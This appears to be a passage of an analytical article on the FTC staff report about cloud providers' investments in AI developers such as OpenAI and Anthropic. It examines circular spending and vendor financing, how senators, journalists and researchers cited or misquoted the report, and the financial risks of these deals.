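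There is no public sign that the FTC is still collecting evidence under its 2024 orders, though it can still use what it learned. Ferguson wrote on the day the report came out that the study concluded within a year, and staff described their work in the past tense. Some accounts still treat the inquiry as open, including Squire Patton Boggs' *FTC Report on the Artificial Intelligence Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement* (2025), which called it "ongoing" a week after the report came out.

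Two other FTC inquiries overlap with the study's subjects. In January 2026 Ferguson said the FTC would examine deals in which a large company hires a startup's leaders and licenses its technology instead of buying the startup, and whether companies use these deals to avoid merger review. Staff had pointed to such deals in their discussion of talent. The agency also has a broad antitrust investigation of Microsoft that covers cloud computing and AI. It predates the staff report, since Bloomberg reported on it in November 2024, two months before staff published. In February 2026 Bloomberg reported that the FTC was questioning Microsoft's competitors, a kind of evidence the study lacked.

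In its 2026 investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, the FTC is looking for possible harm to consumers, and the reported requests do not concern the cloud providers' investments. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that an FTC official confirmed in September that the agency was investigating the potential dangers of AI companies' technology. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands. *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies.

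## How critics of circular AI investment cite the report

"Circular" became a common criticism of AI investment in autumn 2025, eight months after FTC staff published their report. On 22 September the chipmaker Nvidia said it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI to help pay for data centres, which OpenAI committed to filling with millions of Nvidia chips. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia’s OpenAI Deal Fuels ‘Circular’ Financing Concerns* (2025) reported that some analysts asked whether Nvidia was investing to keep companies spending on its own products. Two weeks after Nvidia's announcement, OpenAI agreed to use tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips from Nvidia's rival AMD, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Nvidia Fuel $1 Trillion AI Market With Circular Deals* (2025) reported, and stood to become a large AMD shareholder. Kahn's *Nvidia’s $100 billion OpenAI investment raises eyebrows and a key question*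 (2025) asked how much of the AI boom was just Nvidia's own cash coming back to it.

The FTC's study did not cover the Nvidia or AMD deals. The agency sent neither company an order, and the companies it did study had handed over their last documents a year before the deals. Critics who cite the staff report against these deals are therefore arguing by analogy. The analogy fits Nvidia's deal fairly well because Nvidia planned to own part of a large customer, as Microsoft does, but it fits AMD's deal badly because AMD's customer receives shares in AMD.

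### Circular spending, vendor financing and round-tripping

Vendor financing is an old practice in which a seller lends to or invests in a customer, who then buys from the seller. Carmakers, for instance, lend to car buyers. A seller can lose badly this way without deceiving anyone. Around 2000, telecoms equipment makers lent heavily to young network operators, and when operators failed, the equipment makers lost both the loans and the customers.

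FTC staff used the term "circular spending" for vendor financing by a cloud provider that takes a stake in an AI developer. Nvidia's deal with OpenAI is vendor financing for chips. AMD's deal is closer to a discount given in AMD shares. OpenAI must still find the cash for the chips, though it could raise some by selling the shares.

AI Now Institute's *Investigate Circular Spending Deals Across the AI Supply Chain* quotes a definition of round-tripping, a form of fraud, as "sham trades with no economic substance" that companies use to inflate their results. For example, if two software companies each pay the other $50 million for licences that neither will use, both report $50 million more in revenue without gaining a real customer. The cloud partnerships differ because the developers train and run their models on the servers they pay for.

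A real deal could still become round-tripping if a developer bought capacity it didn't need, or paid an inflated price, so that its investor could report more revenue. The FTC found that the developers received discounts, which suggests they didn't pay inflated prices. FTC staff published nothing on how much of the capacity the developers left unused.

Writers often treat circular deals and vendor financing as the same thing. In *The AI Ouroboros*, published in The American Prospect, McMahon (2025) accused Nvidia of propping up the industry with circular deals, a flow "sometimes called 'vendor financing'". The label fits the Nvidia deal, but vendor financing also includes many ordinary loans to customers who can easily repay them.

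### Early coverage and the senators' letters

Some coverage overstated the FTC staff's findings. Telecoms Chamber's *FTC flags Microsoft, OpenAI antitrust risks* said the FTC had criticised circular spending for skewing market power. Staff described the practice as a possible way to limit the provider's losses, and linked it to competition only through switching costs.

Thurrott reported that "multiple sources" had told the FTC that Microsoft's investment and OpenAI's cloud agreement were not separate. But FTC staff had relied on the companies' own documents, which suggested only that some of the companies saw the two as linked. Staff reported no witness who contradicted a company's public statement. Thurrott also took the dispute to be about OpenAI's exclusive use of Azure, when it was about spending commitments.

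The most prominent misreading came from two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden, who wrote to Google and Microsoft on 8 April 2025 about their partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI. The senators said these partnerships might violate antitrust law. According to *Warren, Wyden Launch Investigation into Google, Microsoft Partnerships with AI Developers* (2025), from Warren's office, the FTC had warned that "these types of partnerships" might pose risks such as "locking in the market dominance of large incumbent technology firms".

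Those last words appear in the staff report's conclusion, which quotes them from an article that Lina Khan published in the New York Times in May 2023, eight months before the FTC opened the study. FTC staff quoted Khan to show that the agency's leaders recognised AI's risks as well as its promise. In the full sentence, Khan wrote that "the expanding adoption of A.I." might lock in the large firms' dominance. The senators' office replaced that phrase with an ellipsis and inserted the partnerships as the subject. The Hill's *Democrats demand information from Microsoft, Google on AI deals* then repeated the altered version. Thurrott, despite its other errors, had quoted the sentence with its original subject.

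The senators could have made a similar point accurately. Khan's article also warned that dominant firms could use their control over cloud services and computing power to exclude rivals, and staff did raise the concern that the partnerships might lock a developer in to its cloud provider. But staff did not try to prove that this lock-in would preserve the dominance of Google or Microsoft.

Warren's office also said these partnerships can involve cloud providers hiring away a developer's best people and licensing its technology, "effectively swallowing the start-up". The staff report quotes that phrase from a New York Times article about Microsoft's deal with Inflection and others like it. Staff treated those deals as a separate kind of transaction from the partnerships. The office called shared board members a "blatant violation" of antitrust law, but staff had given no view on whether Reid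 Hoffman's seats on the Microsoft and OpenAI boards were legal.

The senators asked how much the AI developers had paid their cloud providers, according to DCD's *US senators demand information from Microsoft and Google about AI deals*. Their release did not mention circular spending, but those payments would show how much of each investment had come back to the cloud provider, and how quickly. FTC staff published only what the developers had promised to spend.

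Lawyers have tended to read the report more carefully. *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), an article from the law firm Troutman, describes terms that "could raise future competition concerns" and calls the report's significance uncertain under the Trump administration.

### Lee, Sharma and AI Now

Hera Hyeonseo Lee, a doctoral researcher in sociology, used the report in *What Regulators Should Do About The AI Industry's Hidden Financial Loop* (2026) to support a theory about where the demand for computing comes from. In the theory, which Lee calls the "cloud credit circuit", Microsoft gives OpenAI credits for Azure, and OpenAI spends them on training its models. Microsoft books the usage as cloud revenue, and the revenue growth supports the share price that justifies another investment.

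Lee wrote that the FTC had documented "similar patterns" at Google and Amazon. FTC staff described about half of the pattern, namely the investments and the spending that returns to the investor. They did not examine how the providers booked the revenue or how it affected their share prices. Staff also described commitments, whereas Lee describes credits. A credit is computing that the provider supplies instead of cash, while a commitment is a promise to pay, which can exceed the investment.

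Lee's article correctly says that the FTC "identified the anatomy of the circuit" but did not ask what the circuit produces. Lee is less accurate in saying that the FTC identified "rising switching costs", because FTC staff wrote only that the partnerships could increase these costs.

In *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays*, the economist Sharma (2026) argues that antitrust agencies should make the large technology companies give up their stakes in AI developers. Sharma says this would restore competition and keep one company's failure from bringing down others. Sharma cites Lee for the financial argument and the FTC report for the competition argument, calling the report "the playbook" for bringing the cases.

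That claim is too strong. FTC staff proposed no remedy and left the analysis of competition to future work with "traditional antitrust tools and principles". The report gives a lawyer preparing a case useful leads, such as the parity clause and the flow of financial data, but little of the evidence the case would need. Sharma also states as fact that the partnerships make it harder for new cloud companies and independent AI developers to compete, which staff described only as a possibility.

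Sharma's better evidence comes from emails made public in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In them, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, doubted that OpenAI was close to a breakthrough. His "worst case scenario" was that OpenAI would "ditch Azure for AWS" and then produce a major innovation for Microsoft's competitors. Unlike the FTC's anonymous quotations, the emails identify the company and the executive, and they tie the investment directly to the cloud business. They can also be read innocently, since a company that invests to keep a valuable customer from a rival is competing for that customer.

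Selling the stakes would undo less of the circularity than Sharma suggests. If Amazon sold all its shares in Anthropic, it would no longer be exposed to Anthropic's share price, but Anthropic would still owe Amazon at least $110 billion for computing, and Amazon would still have built data centres for a single very large customer.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, wants federal policymakers to investigate "circular spending deals" and to mark where a sound investment strategy becomes fraudulent round-tripping. Its phrase matches the FTC staff's term, but it doesn't cite the staff report. Its two footnotes are to a podcast and a guide to the circular deals, and its example of good practice is a request by four senators for an inquiry into the debt that pays for AI data centres.

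### Would the developers have bought the computing anyway?

Lee argues that a significant part of the demand for computing is "financially engineered" because the seller supplies the buyer's money. Governments that subsidise data centres could then be paying for capacity whose customers would disappear if the investments stopped. Lee accepts that some of the demand is genuine, so the disagreement is about how much.

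How much demand an investment creates depends on what the developer would have raised and spent without it. In a hypothetical deal, a cloud provider invests $4 billion in a developer, which spends all of it on the provider's cloud. If the developer could have raised the same $4 billion from a pension fund and would then have spent $3 billion on computing, the deal created $1 billion of demand and steered the other $3 billion to the investor. If nobody else would have funded the developer, all $4 billion of spending depended on the deal. FTC staff didn't know which case was closer to the truth, and wrote that it was "not clear" whether developers could have obtained computing and capital without accepting the partnerships' other terms.

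The shortage of servers in 2023 and 2024 counts against the idea that providers were creating artificial demand. One provider was turning startups away, so it could presumably have sold much of its partner's capacity to other customers.

But the report includes the cloud provider's internal complaint about large customers hoarding chips, which helps Lee's case, though none of these critics uses it. Hoarding creates demand for chips that go unused, which is closer to what Lee has in mind than anything in the passage on circular spending. The published text does not show whether the hoarders were the provider's AI partners.

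The companies defend the deals by saying they give developers something they need and could hardly get otherwise. At least one of the five companies wrote in internal documents that only a few developers could push beyond the best existing models, and that partnerships with cloud providers were an important way to obtain enough computing. Sam Altman has said that OpenAI's joint work with Microsoft on infrastructure was "making those models cheaper for our customers". A cloud provider may also be better placed than a bank to finance a developer, because it can watch the developer's usage grow and can reuse the servers if the developer fails. These are good commercial reasons to sign such a contract, but they leave open whether the developer would have bought as much if its money had come from another investor.

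In the earlier deals, the investors' money could have paid for most or all of the developers' promised purchases, but in the newer deals it can pay for only a small part.

| Deal | Investment | Developer's cloud commitment | Most that the investment could cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon-Anthropic, 2023 | $4 billion | $4 billion | 100% |
| Google-Anthropic, by January 2025 | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion | 85% |
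| Microsoft-Anthropic, November 2025 | Up to $5 billion | $30 billion | 17% |
| Microsoft-OpenAI, October 2025 | $13.75 billion, by January 2025 | A further $250 billion | 6% |

The 6% figure for OpenAI is generous, because Microsoft promised its $13.75 billion long before OpenAI made the new commitment, and OpenAI had probably spent much of it. The developers need customers, lenders or other investors to cover the rest. Some of those investors, such as Nvidia with its planned investment in OpenAI, are also suppliers, so the table understates how much supplier money may be circulating. Even so, no cloud provider is now paying for most of its partner's promised purchases.

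### Customers' money and borrowed money

Customers are paying for a growing share. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue (what they would earn in a year at their current pace) to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026. It was at $100 billion by July. Anthropic's alone was about $65 billion in September, roughly double its average pace in the first half of the year.

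Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon, Google and Microsoft would come to very roughly $35 billion a year if spread evenly over the contracts. Revenue at September's pace would cover that, but not the full SpaceX contract as well, which could add around $40 billion a year until 2029. Anthropic can cancel the SpaceX contract, but it needs further growth or new funding to use everything it has ordered.

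The circular deals don't easily explain these sales. A cloud provider can fund a developer's server purchases, but it can't make thousands of other businesses pay for Claude. However, some revenue may come from the investors themselves, since Amazon planned to use Claude in Alexa, and some comes from startups spending their own investors' money. Strong sales also don't prove that customers pay enough to cover the cost of serving them. Todd, who thinks most people underestimated AI, concedes that revenue is the one area where his own forecast, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may prove too high.

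Outsiders can't directly measure the circular share of cloud revenue. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, a 2026 paper on how national and company accounts record AI, notes that the largest cloud providers do not report AI revenue separately from other cloud revenue. Lee adds that Microsoft doesn't break down Azure's revenue by its relationship with the customer. Lee proposes that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, require cloud providers to publish the percentage of their cloud revenue that comes from companies they have invested in or lent to.

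The figure matters to investors even when every sale is real. In the earlier example, a provider pays $4 billion for shares and receives $4 billion for cloud services that cost $2.4 billion to supply. The shares count as an asset, so buying them does not reduce profit. The provider therefore reports a $1.6 billion profit while its cash falls by $2.4 billion. That profit was sound if the shares hold their value. If they become worthless, the provider must write off $4 billion, and the profit will look like its own money coming back.

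Rising share values can also make a company's results look better. According to Sharma, gains on Anthropic added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026, and Alphabet reported about $28.7 billion in similar gains. Neither company had sold the shares. An investor who distrusts these gains can subtract them from earnings, which is harder to do with cloud revenue from a partner.

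The Bank of England worries about who will bear the losses if AI disappoints. Its November 2026 *Financial Stability Report* called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank expected the largest technology companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice the previous year's amount and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The Bank also credited the AI boom with supporting economic growth.

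Todd's figures and the Bank's warning are compatible, because sales can grow quickly while companies borrow in expectation of even faster growth. If that growth falls short, circular deals increase the losses of the companies that signed them. For example, if Anthropic's sales fell short, Amazon could lose payments from one of its largest cloud customers and have to write down its stake in Anthropic in the same quarter, while still owing its own bondholders.
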